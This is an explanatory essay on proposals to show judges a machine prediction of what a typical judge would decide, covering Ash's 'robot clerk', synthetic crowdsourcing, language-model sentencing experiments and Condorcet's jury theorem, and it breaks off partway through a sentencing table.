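# Showing judges a prediction of what a typical judge would decide, and when to leave the judge to decide alone

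## The proposal to give judges a robot clerk

A robot clerk is a program that uses the facts of a case to predict what previous judges would probably have decided, and shows the prediction to the judge deciding the case. The judge can follow it or ignore it. When the prediction is close to even odds, the judge decides without it. The name refers to the law clerk, an assistant (often a recent graduate) who in many courts reads the papers first and tells the judge how the case looks.

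The proposal comes from Elliott Ash, an economist with a law degree who was then at the University of Warwick. Ash made the argument in *Judge, Jury, and EXEcute File*, a paper on automation in law that the Social Market Foundation, a London think tank, published in June 2018. Ash made it again that year in *Research Summary on Legal Automation*, a submission to the Commission on Justice in Wales, which was reviewing the justice system in Wales. Only one paragraph of the submission covers the robot clerk, and the rest deals with legal databases, contract software and bias in criminal justice, so a reader has to infer much of the design.

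### What Ash proposed

A machine-learning model is trained on past cases, each stored as a description of the evidence and the decision the court reached. The model adjusts its estimate step by step until it fits the recorded decisions as closely as the data allow. Ash describes this as approximating the legal rules that judges use. The better the approximation, the more cases the model predicts correctly. In the studies Ash cites, reported accuracy ranged from 67% to 88%, depending on the kind of decision.

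Ash calls the target of this process the "true legal rule", which seems too strong. A model of this kind can only learn regularities in what judges did, given the recorded facts. If judges respond to how a witness comes across, the model will miss that when the database has no field for it, and it may well learn any response they have to something the law tells them to disregard.

Once the model exists, someone enters the evidence in a new case, the model returns a prediction, and the judge treats it as one input among others. Ash expects the judge to draw on "a wider range of factors" than the model has. In uncertain cases, which the submission defines only as "near 50/50", the decision stays "wholly" with the human judge.

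The judge formally decides every case in this design, including those where the program is nearly certain, so the word "wholly" only adds something if the prediction plays no part in the close cases. It also implies, though Ash doesn't say so, that the prediction partly determines the decision in the other cases.

Ash proposes the robot clerk mainly to save time. Many cases, and probably most, are clear-cut on the merits, and a clerk could easily work them out in an hour or two. But clerks in many courts, including many state courts in the United States, don't have that time. A program that needs a second or two would free up a lot of time. Ash argues that it would also make judges more consistent with one another, because the prediction reflects what the average judge would do, so individual judges' leanings cancel out.

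The saving depends on how the judge uses the tool. A judge who reads the whole file before looking at the prediction saves nothing. Someone also has to convert the papers into data the program can read, and Ash doesn't estimate the cost of that step.

The two benefits also come from different cases. Time savings come from the clear-cut ones, but when a case is clear to everybody, judges mostly agree already, so there is little inconsistency to remove. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) trained a separate model for each of a group of magistrate judges and found that small, readable formulas could capture most of what each judge did. Yet in some cases the judges differed substantially from one another, and similar defendants got different treatment. The outcome of a case can therefore depend on which judge hears it, even when the case is routine for every judge.

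Routine decisions seem to follow patterns that the robot clerk could learn. But if half the judges would reliably grant a request and the other half would reliably refuse it, a prediction that pools them all would be 50/50. Under Ash's rule, the tool would then offer no prediction, even though these are the cases where judges are most inconsistent. The gain in consistency has to come from lopsided splits, where, say, eight judges in ten would decide one way and the case happens to reach one of the other two.

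### Ash's own warnings

Averaging removes a bias only if it differs from judge to judge. Ash thinks the more serious problem is that judges may be biased on average, because a model trained on their decisions will then reproduce the bias. The submission's example is the treatment of Black defendants in the United States, who get bail less often, face more serious charges for the same acts and receive longer sentences. Keeping a human in charge is a weak safeguard, since a judge who shares the bias has no particular reason to notice it in the prediction.

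The other worry is that people could game the program. Lawyers, including prosecutors, could learn to present evidence that looks innocuous to a person but pushes the program toward a particular result. People outside the courtroom might also learn which legally relevant acts the program ignores, and behave accordingly.

Secrecy would make gaming harder, but the Social Market Foundation's press release for the June paper pointed out that nobody can properly scrutinise or challenge a program if outsiders can't see how it works. Ash prefers openness, and the submission ends by favouring non-profit, open-source tools. Ash offers no fix for the gaming that openness would make easier.

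### How the idea travelled

The press release opened with the prospect of computers that would soon "predict – and decide" trials and might replace human judges. It mentioned the robot clerk further down, as one of several uses. Scottish Legal News' *AI predicts outcomes of trials with high success rate* opened with the accuracy figures and quoted Ash on the robot clerk, but left out the sentence about uncertain cases, so its readers would not have learned that the tool was meant to leave those cases to the judge.

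Others independently reached a position similar to Ash's. Legal Futures' *Robot judges less likely than AI-assisted judges, QC predicts* reported that Charles Ciumei, a London barrister who specialises in technology disputes, thought prediction tools to assist judges were more achievable than robot judges.

The Commission on Justice in Wales did not take up the proposal. Its final report, *Justice in Wales for the People of Wales* (2019), made 78 recommendations, none of which would show judges a prediction. A few concern technology, such as making digital court services accessible throughout Wales and teaching "law tech" to every law student.

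### Three other designs, and a close relative

People discussing AI in court often confuse several tools. The table shows how the robot clerk differs from the three they most often confuse with it.

| Design | What it produces | Who decides the case | What one can check it against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot clerk | The probability that earlier judges would have decided a given way | The judge | Decisions by judges who did not see the prediction |
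| Risk assessment | An estimate of what a person will do, such as reoffend or miss a court date | The judge | What the person later does |
| Program that decides alone | The decision itself | The program | No agreed yardstick |
| Language model for research or drafting | Text: precedents, summaries, draft reasons | The judge | The law and documents it draws on |

Risk assessment is the one already familiar from American courts. In the best-known case, State v. Loomis, a judge used a tool called COMPAS when sentencing Eric Loomis to six years in prison, the ABA Journal recounts. COMPAS had used an interview and his criminal history to estimate how likely Loomis was to reoffend. The Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled in 2016 that the judge's use of COMPAS did not violate Loomis's right to due process.

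COMPAS predicted whether a defendant would reoffend, and the judge still had to work out what followed from that. A robot clerk predicts what a typical judge would decide, so its output already suggests an outcome. A risk score is wrong when people don't behave as predicted, but a robot clerk can predict decisions perfectly and still pass on the judges' own mistakes. Ash moves from one to the other while discussing bias, which makes the difference easy to miss.

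The same model could run a robot clerk or a program that decides cases by itself. *The Ethics of Automating Legal Actors* (2023) points out that many legal language-processing models learn from judgments, and so are in effect models of judges. The paper argues against giving them the judge's job, because judges in common law systems shape the law as well as apply it, and current models come nowhere near being able to do so. With a robot clerk, a human keeps that role, at least formally, but the objection would apply again if judges followed the prediction nearly every time.

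Language models that search for precedents or draft text offer a different kind of help, and they are what many people now picture when they hear "AI clerk". Ash has since worked on one such tool. *Courts of Tomorrow* (Ash, 2025) reports a trial in Pakistan that gave judges a tool for searching, citing and summarising case law. These tools differ from a robot clerk in the job they do. A language model could also power a robot clerk if it gave the judge a probability for each outcome.

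The most similar proposal in the literature is the "AI staff attorney" that Eugene Volokh, a law professor at UCLA, imagined a few months after Ash's submission. Volokh's *Chief Justice Robots* first describes a version that writes an opinion following the judge's instructions. The second version also proposes the result. It writes an opinion for every plausible outcome, scores each for how likely it is to persuade, and gives the judge the highest-scoring one as a draft.

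Like the robot clerk, this program proposes an outcome that the judge can reject. But it also gives an argument that the judge can read and criticize, while Ash's app gives only a prediction. The program has no equivalent of the 50/50 rule. If two opposite opinions score almost the same, it still submits the one with the slightly higher score, and the judge may never learn how close the scores were.

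Volokh is also much more specific about testing. A panel of experts would compare the program's work with that of, say, ten average human performers, without knowing whose is whose, and the program would pass if it did at least as well as the average. The experts would judge legal opinions by how persuasive they are, because people disagree about which answers are correct, but an evaluator can always report whether an opinion persuaded them. If judges then found that they almost never needed to revise the program's drafts, Volokh would consider "promoting" it from adviser to judge. Ash treats replacing judges as many years away and proposes the robot clerk for the short term.

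### The terms, in a hundred benefit appeals

Ash's rule about uncertain cases needs some vocabulary before anyone can apply it. Suppose a tribunal has 100 appeals from people whom an agency has refused a disability benefit, and each appeal either succeeds or fails. For each one the program gives a *predicted probability*, a number between 0 and 1, that the appeal would succeed. These figures are invented:

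| Appeals | Predicted probability of success | Likelier outcome | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.90 | Succeeds | 0.90 |
| 10 | 0.60 | Succeeds | 0.60 |
| 20 | 0.45 | Fails | 0.55 |
| 40 | 0.20 | Fails | 0.80 |

*Confidence* is the probability of the more likely outcome. An appeal with a 0.20 chance of success has a 0.80 chance of failing, so the confidence is 0.80. With two possible outcomes, confidence is never below 0.5.

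The *threshold* is the confidence below which the judge decides alone. If it is 0.75, the program shows its prediction in the first and last groups, 70 appeals in all, so its *coverage* is 70%. The other 30 appeals fall in the *uncertain band*, here the predicted probabilities between 0.25 and 0.75.

*Calibration* is how closely the program's predicted chances of success match the share of appeals that succeed before judges who have not seen the prediction. If the program is well calibrated, about 27 of the 30 appeals in the first group would succeed before such judges, and about 8 of the 40 in the last. The likelier outcome would then match the judges' decisions in 59 of the 70 appeals where the program shows it (84%), but in only 17 of the 30 in the uncertain band (57%), which is not much better than tossing a coin.

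To be useful, a program must be well calibrated and also able to tell cases apart. The expected successes in the table add up to exactly 50, so a program that gave every appeal a probability of 0.5 would also be calibrated, but it would never have anything to show the judge.

### What the submission leaves open

Ash doesn't specify a threshold for "near 50/50." In the tribunal above, raising the threshold from 0.75 to 0.85 would reduce the number of appeals covered from 70 to 30, and the more likely outcome would then match the judges' decisions 90% of the time. Whether the higher threshold is better depends on how much harm a misleading prediction does and how much judges' time is worth, and Ash doesn't discuss either.

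The submission also doesn't specify when the judge sees the prediction. It calls the prediction an input, which implies that the judge sees it before making the final decision, but that could mean before opening the file or after forming a provisional view. The prediction would need to come early to save time, but a judge who wants to form an independent opinion would presumably prefer to see it later.

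A harder gap is that the submission doesn't say what makes a decision right. In 11 of the 70 appeals where the program shows a prediction, judges working without it would have gone the other way. Those judges might have been mistaken, or something in the hearing that never reached the database might equally have properly changed the result. Ash's measure of accuracy counts all 11 against the program. But the warning about average bias only makes sense if a decision can match what most judges would do and still be wrong, so Ash must have some further standard in mind.

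Before a court installs a robot clerk, it should want evidence of how the predictions affect judges' decisions. Ash's accuracy figures describe programs working on their own. To find out whether judges who see the predictions decide faster, more consistently or better, researchers have to compare them with judges who don't. The need for this evidence is more pressing than it was in 2018. According to the Nuffield Foundation's *Artificial intelligence & justice* (2026), AI is spreading through the justice system in England and Wales faster than anyone can independently evaluate its full effects, and some of that is informal use by judges themselves.

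## How a model of the typical judge is built

Ash says little about how to build the program. Hannah Laqueur, of the University of California, Davis, and Ryan Copus, a law professor at the University of Missouri-Kansas City, give much more detail in *Machines Finding Injustice* (2020). They call their method "synthetic crowdsourcing". They want courts to use the predictions to pick out decisions for review, not to guide judges beforehand, but the model would be the same either way.

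The model of the typical judge is based on an imaginary vote. Every judge on the court decides every case several times, independently and under different conditions, such as in the morning and in the afternoon, or after the judge's football team has won and after it has lost. All the votes together determine the outcome. No court could hold such a vote in practice, but a model trained on ordinary decisions can estimate the result.

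In the simplest example, a court hears three types of case. Litigants win 90% of type X cases, 10% of type Y and 50% of type Z. Somebody who loses a type X case probably had the bad luck to get a harsh judge, a judge in a harsh mood, or one who had just granted five requests in a row and felt some pressure to refuse the next. A win in a type Y case is likewise probably good luck. The even split in type Z cases reflects real disagreement among the judges.

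A robot clerk would show the judge a probability of 0.9 in a type X case and 0.1 in a type Y case, and would let the judge decide type Z cases alone. But real cases come in a nearly endless number of types and nobody has labelled them, so most of the work is finding past cases that resemble the new one.

### Collecting cases and choosing inputs

A model of the typical judge is built from a table with a row for each past case, columns that describe the case, and a last column for what the court decided. Copus (2020), in *Statistical Precedent*, built such a table for the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States. Copus and a colleague wrote a script that extracted information from the docket sheets (the court's log of each case) for civil cases between 1996 and 2012. The columns included the subject of the dispute, who had won in the lower court, which judge had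 heard the case there, the number of parties, whether anyone was litigating without a lawyer, and what kind of lawyers the others had. The last column recorded whether the appeal judges reversed the lower court.

These inputs cover who was suing whom and roughly about what, but they include almost nothing about the arguments. The table didn't show whether the lower court had held a trial, how closely the appeal judges were supposed to review its decision, or how good the briefs were. Copus thinks a model could include all of these with full access to the federal courts' electronic records, and offers this one only as a proof of concept.

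Judgmental bootstrapping, an older way of modelling experts, uses only the information the expert used. Laqueur and Copus include any variable that improves the predictions, except "noise variables", which they have good reason to think are unrelated to the merits of a case. Examples of noise variables are which judge heard the case, the results of the preceding cases, the time of day and the weather.

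Leaving out the judge is what makes the model describe a typical one. Write g₁(x) for the chance that the first judge grants a request with recorded facts x, g₂(x) for the second judge's chance, and so on. Write w₁(x), w₂(x) and so on for the share of such cases that each judge hears. A model that has the facts but not the judge can only learn the average:

p(x) = w₁(x)·g₁(x) + w₂(x)·g₂(x) + …

If the court assigns cases at random, each judge's share of the cases does not depend on the facts, so p(x) is an average over the whole court.

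The model's predictions can be badly wrong if cases aren't assigned to judges at random. Suppose a court hears housing and benefit cases, and a lenient judge grants 80% of requests of both kinds while a strict one grants 40%. If the cases are split evenly between them at random, the model predicts 60% for both kinds. But if the strict judge hears all the housing cases and the lenient one all the benefit cases, the model predicts 40% for housing and 80% for benefits, so a difference between the judges looks like a difference between the kinds of case. Deleting the judges' names from the table doesn't help, because the subject of each case still identifies the judge.

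Even with random assignment, the average isn't quite the imaginary vote, because judges who hear more cases count for more and judges who retired years ago still count. Copus suggests giving more weight to recent years and less to judges who have left. Copus also tried putting the appeal judges back into the model by predicting how each of a thousand panels would decide each case and using those predictions to adjust the court-wide estimate. The panel predictions were informative. When the predicted chance of reversal was one percentage point higher for the assigned panel than for the court as a whole, the actual reversal rate was about 1.2 points higher.

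What counts as noise depends on which court the model describes. A trial judge's identity would be noise in a model of the trial court, but Copus uses it as an input in a model of the appeal court, where it may well indicate how sound the decision under appeal is.

Excluding noise does not reduce the biases that most judges share, which were Ash's main worry. Because the model is only meant to direct judges' attention, Copus accepts that it mixes legally relevant and irrelevant factors. But Copus sees serious problems with using it to guide decisions on the merits, which is what a robot clerk does.

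### Fitting the model

Copus uses an example to explain the statistical problem with a judge estimating the chance of reversal by hand. The judge has a case involving a plaintiff without a lawyer, and she finds that the court reversed 16% of such cases over ten years. That category seems too broad, so she adds every detail she can think of to her search and finds no matching cases. She drops two of the details and finds six cases, four of them reversed. She drops one more, whether the lower court published its opinion, and finds 231 cases, 21 of them reversed. Her estimate of the chance of reversal is therefore either about two-thirds or less than one in ten, depending on whether she includes that last detail.

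A narrow search for similar past cases can find too few to estimate from reliably, but a broader search includes cases that may differ from the current one in important ways. Statisticians call this the trade-off between bias and variance. Ten yes-or-no facts make 1,024 possible combinations, so a database of 10,000 cases would hold an average of only about ten cases for each combination.

A machine-learning model can give a detail partial weight. It learns from all the cases how much a detail usually changes the odds, and applies that even to a combination of details that has hardly ever come up. To decide how much each detail should count, the software fits many candidate models on one part of the data and checks their predictions on another part. Copus gave it three methods: a regression that drops unhelpful variables, an average of many decision trees, and a sequence of trees in which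 each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. The sequence of trees predicted best, and the final model used it alone.

Copus trained the model on 16,357 decisions from 1996 to 2010 and tested it on 1,890 from 2011 and 2012. The predicted chances of reversal ran from 7% to 61%, with most between 30% and 40%. The predictions were about right on average, with the reversal rate rising by 1.06 percentage points for each one-point rise in the prediction. The model was less good at telling cases apart. Given one case that the court reversed and one it affirmed, it ranked the reversed one higher about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Copus warns against reading too much into the 70% figure, since even a perfect model of the whole court would score below 100% if the court's panels are inconsistent.

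With a threshold of 0.75, a robot clerk built on this model would offer a prediction only when the chance of reversal was 25% or lower, so it would only ever predict that the judge would affirm. Better inputs might change that, but a court should check for it, because a tool that only predicts one outcome may push decisions toward that outcome.

Whoever builds the model can also influence its results to some extent. Copus admits that it would have been possible to drop a method whose results looked wrong and try others until one gave more agreeable results. The proposed remedy is an annual public competition to predict the coming year's decisions. The court would adopt the most accurate entry.

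### Parole hearings in California

In a doctoral dissertation, *Machine Learning and the Reliability of Adjudication*, Copus demonstrated synthetic crowdsourcing on an original dataset of California parole hearings. These hearings suit the method partly because the state's parole board holds around 6,000 a year, all on whether a prisoner would pose an unreasonable risk to the public if released. According to *The Recon Approach* (Bell, Hong and colleagues, 2021), one commissioner usually presides with the help of a deputy, and has broad discretion. Hong's doctoral thesis found that commissioners vary widely in how punitive they are and that who presides significantly influences the outcome, which leaves the method plenty of noise to average out.

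The inputs are harder to get. The board has a file on each prisoner, which includes the offence, a psychological risk score, the prison record and letters of support. It then holds a hearing that typically lasts two to three hours, according to *A Computational Analysis of California Parole Suitability Hearings*, in which Laqueur and Venancio analysed more than 8,000 transcripts from 2011 to 2014 by machine. Bell and colleagues had 35,105 transcripts from 2007 to 2018. They describe software that would read such a collection and produce a spreadsheet with perhaps fifty facts about each hearing, such as the conviction, time served and number of rehabilitation programmes completed.

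A model that relies on facts extracted from a hearing transcript can't advise a commissioner who is preparing for that hearing, because the transcript doesn't exist yet. A model that uses only the file could give its prediction before the hearing, but it would leave out the hearing itself, where the board tries to find out how the prisoner has changed.

Laqueur and Copus have also worked on parole in New York, but their model there predicts arrests, so it is a risk assessment. They used it to estimate that the New York board could have more than doubled its release rate without any increase in arrests. A model trained to predict the same board's decisions would have reproduced the low release rate and shown it to the commissioners as normal.

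### What the records leave out

Even a full transcript records only what was said. If commissioners also respond to a prisoner's manner, two hearings that look identical in the data may have been an obvious grant and an obvious refusal. The model will predict about a 50% chance of a grant for both, although the commissioners found neither case difficult.

Laqueur and Copus note that a model is also harder to build when a court doesn't record how settlements came out. The remaining cases are probably not a fair sample, since parties who can both see how a case would end have good reason to settle it. The model's predictions are therefore least reliable for the kind of case that usually settles. For a similar reason, Laqueur and Copus would model a trial court on its own decisions rather than on the minority that reach appeal.

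The records also don't show how sure the judge was. A narrow grant and a decisive one are both recorded as a 1. If every judge on a court would only just grant a certain request, the model will predict a grant with near certainty. A high predicted probability therefore means that judges would agree on the result, but they might still find the case close. Laqueur and Copus think their method would work particularly well for outcomes that are amounts, because an amount reveals more about the judge's assessment than a yes or no does.

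A developer without a record of real decisions might ask people to mark the facts of each case and then work out the verdict from the marks. Zewe, in *Study: AI models fail to reproduce human judgements about rule violations*, describes an experiment by Aparna Balagopalan, Marzyeh Ghassemi and colleagues which suggests that a model built this way would predict too many violations. In one part of the experiment, one group looked at photos of dogs and noted whether each dog seemed aggressive. Another group was told that a block of flats banned aggressive dogs, and said whether each dog broke the rule. The first group's descriptions implied more violations than the second group found. Across four sets of material, the gap ranged from 8% for photos of clothing under a dress code to 20% for the dogs. A model trained on the descriptions over-predicted violations, and it was even less accurate on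 items that people disagreed about.

The researchers had not yet repeated the experiment with lawyers, and they could only guess why the gap existed. Synthetic crowdsourcing avoids the main problem anyway, because the last column of its table holds real decisions by judges. The other columns could still have a smaller version of the problem. Researchers fill them in for old cases with nothing at stake, but a court official would fill them in for a new case knowing that a prediction depends on them. Ghassemi thinks people label features differently when they know the labels will be used to make a judgment. If so, the official might describe a new case more leniently than the researchers described an identical old one.

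### Asking a language model instead

Building a predictor takes thousands of past decisions and a lot of data cleaning. One could instead give the case papers to a general-purpose language model and ask what the judge should do. Two recent experiments seem to give conflicting evidence on whether its answers would resemble a typical judge's.

A University of Haifa study, *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026), compared sentences from GPT, Gemini and Claude with those of 123 retired judges in two fictional cases, involving rape and violence. The models' sentences varied less than the judges'. They were also closer to the judges' average than the judges' own sentences were, which the study presents as a sign that well-prompted models can sentence more accurately than people.

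That standard is easier to meet than it sounds. If half the judges would give four years and half would give twelve, the average is eight, and every judge is four years away from it. A program that always answered eleven would be only three years away, closer than any judge. Two cases are also too few to show whether the models' sentences rise and fall from case to case as judges' sentences do.

In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) tested GPT-5 on a question with a more definite legal answer, which 61 American federal judges had faced in an earlier experiment by Daniel Klerman and Holger Spamann. A woman is severely injured in a car accident while a friend is driving, and a court values her pain and suffering at $750,000. Kansas law would limit her recovery for this to $250,000, while Nebraska law has no cap. A Wyoming judge must apply the law of the state where the accident happened.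 South Dakota has a looser standard, under which a judge applies the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. The experimenters took this to mean the state where the woman and her friend both lived. They also varied which of them was more sympathetic, making eight versions of the case.

GPT-5 gave the answer that the experimenters counted as legally correct in all 200 runs. The judges gave it 52% of the time. Their results varied a great deal between versions:

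| Court | Accident in | More sympathetic party | Legally correct choice | Judges who made it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Dakota | Kansas | Plaintiff | Nebraska | 54% |
| South Dakota | Kansas | Defendant | Nebraska | 75% |
| South Dakota | Nebraska | Plaintiff | Kansas | 18% |
| South Dakota | Nebraska | Defendant | Kansas | 33% |
| Wyoming | Kansas | Plaintiff | Kansas | 33% |
| Wyoming | Kansas | Defendant | Kansas | 100% |
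| Wyoming | Nebraska | Plaintiff | Nebraska | 100% |
| Wyoming | Nebraska | Defendant | Nebraska | 75% |

Each percentage is based on only a few judges, so the exact figures are unreliable. But in three of the eight versions, most judges chose the other state even though the law pointed to Kansas, with its cap on damages. GPT-5 chose Kansas in all three, as the minority of judges did. Posner and Saran suggest that the judges were reluctant to leave a badly injured woman with a third of her damages, and that South Dakota's looser standard gave them more room to avoid doing so.

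The judges may not have been wrong. Posner and Saran doubt that South Dakota law requires the answer the experimenters had in mind, and many legal scholars think judges should sometimes bend a rule to reach a just result. A robot clerk only has to report what judges would probably do, whether or not they are right. A predictor trained on enough decisions like these would reflect the judges' dislike of the cap, which did not appear in GPT-5's decisions.

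GPT-5 also gave the same answer in all 25 runs of each version, so a court couldn't get a probability by running it many times and counting the answers. The count would be 100% even in the version where the judges split 54 to 46, and Ash's rule about uncertain cases would never apply. Posner and Saran mention an experiment on older models, in which Andrew Blair-Stanek and Benjamin Van Durme put the same legal disputes to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 more than once. Some models gave inconsistent answers in up to half of the disputes, but that inconsistency doesn't measure disagreement among judges either.

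GPT-5 was told to decide the case, and it might answer differently if a robot clerk asked it to predict other people's decisions. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) tried something like this with GPT-4o, using a war crimes appeal that 31 federal judges had decided in another experiment. The judges had leaned toward a sympathetic defendant and given precedent less weight. GPT-4o followed precedent and sympathy didn't affect its decisions, much as with law students, and prompting it to emulate federal judges didn't make it behave like them. Posner and Saran suggest that the developer may have trained the model to respect the rule of law, or that the model may have learned the official account that judges give of their work.

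Newer models won't necessarily be better at predicting judges. In the accident case, Gemini 3 Pro matched GPT-5's perfect score for legal correctness, while the older GPT-4o's decisions reflected some of the judges' reluctance to apply the cap. As the models got better at applying the law, they became less like these judges. The successors to GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro may predict judges better when asked, but a high score for legal correctness isn't evidence that they do.

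In *Can Doctrine Harness Silicon Law Clerks?*, Engel, Hermstrüwer and Kruse (2026) gave seven models the facts of 13 freedom-of-assembly cases and asked them to predict how the European Court of Human Rights would decide each one and why. In one condition the models had only the case description. In another they also got an outline of the steps the court follows: whether the right applies, whether the state interfered with it, whether the interference was justified, and what follows. In the other four, software added relevant material on the court's doctrine, as passages from the court's own guide, a map of how its legal concepts connect, or a combination of the two.

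The newest models did impressively well even without the added material, but it brought both their outcomes and their reasons significantly closer to the court's. That is encouraging for anyone who wants doctrine to constrain an AI clerk. It is weaker evidence about how well the models predict decisions, because with 13 cases a single changed outcome moves the score by almost eight percentage points. Only GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 had training data that ended before the test cases. The others, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, may have been trained on the court's decisions. Engel and colleagues reply that a model with near-perfect recall would have scored almost perfectly without the added material, and that recall doesn't explain why the material made a difference.

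A court could ask a language model for a probability and correct it using the court's past decisions, but that would require much of the same database as training a predictor. For now, a language model looks more useful for reading the files and filling in the database's columns. A model trained on the court's own decisions would then produce the probability.

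## When the typical decision is better than one judge's decision

If a judge learns that eight in ten of her colleagues would refuse an appeal, she needs a further reason to treat their view as evidence of how the appeal should be decided. The usual argument is that judges on the same court differ often enough that any one of them may disagree with most of the others, and that pooling many people's judgments tends to remove the errors that only some of them make.

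### How often the result depends on the judge

Researchers usually measure disagreement by comparing the decisions of judges who differ in some trait. American federal appeals courts assign cases to panels of three judges at random, so if one type of panel consistently reaches different results from another, the judges are the likely cause. Copus cites work by Cass Sunstein and coauthors, who found that panels of three Democratic appointees were 46% more likely than panels of three Republican appointees to decide for the plaintiff in a sex discrimination case. Cohen (2024) studied about 650,000 appeals court decisions and found that the party of the appointing president helps predict the outcome in categories that make up more than 90% of the caseload, not only in political cases.

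These comparisons understate the disagreement, because two judges appointed by the same president can disagree with each other, and differences in opposite directions cancel out in an average. Suppose one panel reverses 50% of contract appeals and 10% of employment appeals, and another panel does the opposite. If the two kinds of appeal are equally common, both panels reverse 30% overall, yet they would disagree in at least 40% of cases. They would disagree in more if the second panel reversed any contract appeals that the first would not.

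In *Measuring how much judges matter for case outcomes*, Copus and Hübert (2025) use machine learning to find disagreement that the older methods miss. They estimate that at least 38% of Ninth Circuit cases could come out differently if a different panel heard them.

Copus's earlier article describes one way to make this kind of estimate. Copus modelled each judge's votes separately, because the same three judges rarely sit together and there is too little data to model each panel directly. Copus then built a comparison model from a sample of other judges' votes. The gap between the two predictions shows how far that judge is likely to depart from colleagues in a given case. The comparison has to allow for the amount of data behind each model. Otherwise, two panels that decided every case identically could appear to disagree, because a model built from few cases might predict a 30% chance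 of reversal for everyone, while one built from more cases might predict 10% for people without lawyers and 50% for the rest. Because judges on a panel influence one another, Copus also trained a model of how three judges' leanings combine into one decision, and used it to produce the predictions for a thousand panels.

The 38% isn't an error rate, because it doesn't show which panel is right. It also doesn't show how lopsided the disagreements are, and a robot clerk can only help with the lopsided ones. The Ninth Circuit may also be unusually inconsistent. One of its judges told Congress that more than 3,000 combinations of judges could end up on a panel, and Copus and Hübert (2023), in *Jackpot Justice?*, found more inconsistency there than in the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court based in New York.

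Still, judges elsewhere have stable habits of their own. Zambrano (2025) trained models on individual French judges' child custody rulings and found that each model captured patterns that did not carry over to other judges.

### Models that beat the people they copy

If there is a right answer, disagreement shows that some judges are wrong, but it doesn't show that the typical decision is better. The best evidence that it is better comes from judgmental bootstrapping, the older method that Laqueur and Copus built on. A researcher fits a formula that predicts an expert's ratings of many cases from the information the expert had, then uses the formula's ratings instead of the expert's. The researcher doesn't use the outcomes of the cases to fit the formula, yet it often predicts those outcomes better than the expert does.

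The idea goes back to early twentieth-century work on judging corn, and the psychologist Robyn Dawes named it in 1971. Another psychologist, Lewis Goldberg, published the best-known test of it in 1970. Twenty-nine clinicians had used personality test scores to try to tell psychotic patients from neurotic ones, and Goldberg fitted a simple formula to each clinician's judgments. Most of the formulas were more accurate than the clinicians they copied, though usually not by much.

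An expert's rating has three parts: a consistent response to the recorded facts, a response to useful information that nobody recorded, and noise from fatigue, mood or whatever the expert saw just before. The formula keeps only the first part, so it is more accurate than the expert when noise hurts the expert's accuracy more than the unrecorded information helps it. Laqueur and Copus report that such models have outperformed experts in many fields, but warn that they can do badly where a decision takes nuanced judgment, because researchers often can't measure much of what the expert relied on.

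Unrecorded information seems especially likely to matter in a courtroom. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) tested this on New York City judges who decide whether defendants wait for trial at home or in jail. The law there bases that decision on what the judge thinks the defendant would do if released, so researchers can check it against the defendant's later conduct.

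Their main model is a risk assessment, but they also trained a model on the judges' own decisions, and this "predicted judge" is much closer to a robot clerk. Releasing the defendants it predicted judges were most likely to release would have led to fewer failures than the judges' actual choices, at the same overall release rate. If judges learned something useful from a defendant's manner in court, or from anything else missing from the data, they should have done better than the model. On balance, whatever they were responding to beyond the recorded facts seems to have misled them.

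Comparisons like this are hard to make because no one can observe whether a jailed defendant would have missed a court date if released. Kleinberg and colleagues use the fact that some judges are more lenient than others. They start with the defendants whom lenient judges released, whose conduct is on record, and have a model choose which of them to jail until the jailing rate matches that of stricter judges.

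This is encouraging evidence for the robot clerk, but bail decisions can be checked against what happens later, and Laqueur and Copus point out that most legal decisions can't. No later event will show whether a workplace was a hostile environment or whether someone breached a contract. We can only infer whether a predicted judge would do better than a real one on those questions from fields where decisions can be checked against outcomes.

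### Condorcet's theorem and its conditions

Where nobody can keep score, Laqueur and Copus fall back on a theorem about voting that the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose a case has a right answer, each judge has a chance p of finding it, and the judges vote independently. With three judges, the majority is right if all three are right or exactly two are:

P = p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

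If p is 0.6, this comes to 0.216 + 0.432, or about 65%, a little better than one judge's 60%. With 11 judges it is 75%, and with 101 judges 98%. The imaginary vote of the whole court should therefore be right much more often than whichever judge hears the case.

The theorem also implies that when p is below 0.5, adding judges makes the majority less likely to be right. If p is 0.4, a majority of three is right 35% of the time and a majority of 101 only 2% of the time. Laqueur and Copus note that not every judge has to be better than a coin toss, as long as the judges are on average. That is probably a modest assumption about professional judges over all the cases they hear, but it has to hold for the case at hand.

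Suppose 80% of cases are ordinary ones, in which each judge has a 70% chance of being right. The other 20% are misleading, perhaps because a standard precedent points the wrong way, and each judge has only a 20% chance. A single judge is then right in 60% of all cases, the same as before. But a majority of 101 judges would get nearly all the ordinary cases right and the misleading ones wrong, so it would be right 80% of the time rather than 98%, and adding more judges would not help.

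The votes in this example aren't independent over the whole caseload, because when one judge gets a case wrong, the others probably do too. The philosopher Franz Dietrich made a general version of this point in 2008. For a single fixed case, the judges' votes may well be independent, but we can't be confident that each is more likely to be right than wrong. We can be more confident of that for a case picked at random, but then the votes are no longer independent. Judges read the same briefs, follow the same precedents and have had much the same training, so they very likely share some errors.

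Going from 60% to 80% would still be a big improvement. But the theorem applies to careful votes by judges looking at the same case, while a predictor learns from the court's decisions in other cases, some of them hurried. Copus considers appeals that judges mostly leave to staff, checking a recommendation only if it favours reversal. If 75% of panels would reverse after a careful look, but a fifth of those affirm by mistake, the records will show a reversal rate of 60%. Copus worries most about people without lawyers, whose appeals are often handled this way. One proposed remedy is to have committees of lawyers and professors study some of these cases carefully and add their decisions to the training data.

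### Less noise, same bias

The effect of averaging is easier to see when the decision is an amount. Suppose five judges would give the same offender different sentences, and the right sentence is 24 months. (These figures are invented, and nobody could know the right sentence.) A robot clerk shows each judge the typical sentence, which is the average of the five, and each judge moves their own sentence halfway toward it.

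| Judge | Sentence alone (months) | Error | Sentence after seeing the average | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 18 | −6 | 24 | 0 |
| B | 24 | 0 | 27 | +3 |
| C | 30 | +6 | 30 | +6 |
| D | 36 | +12 | 33 | +9 |
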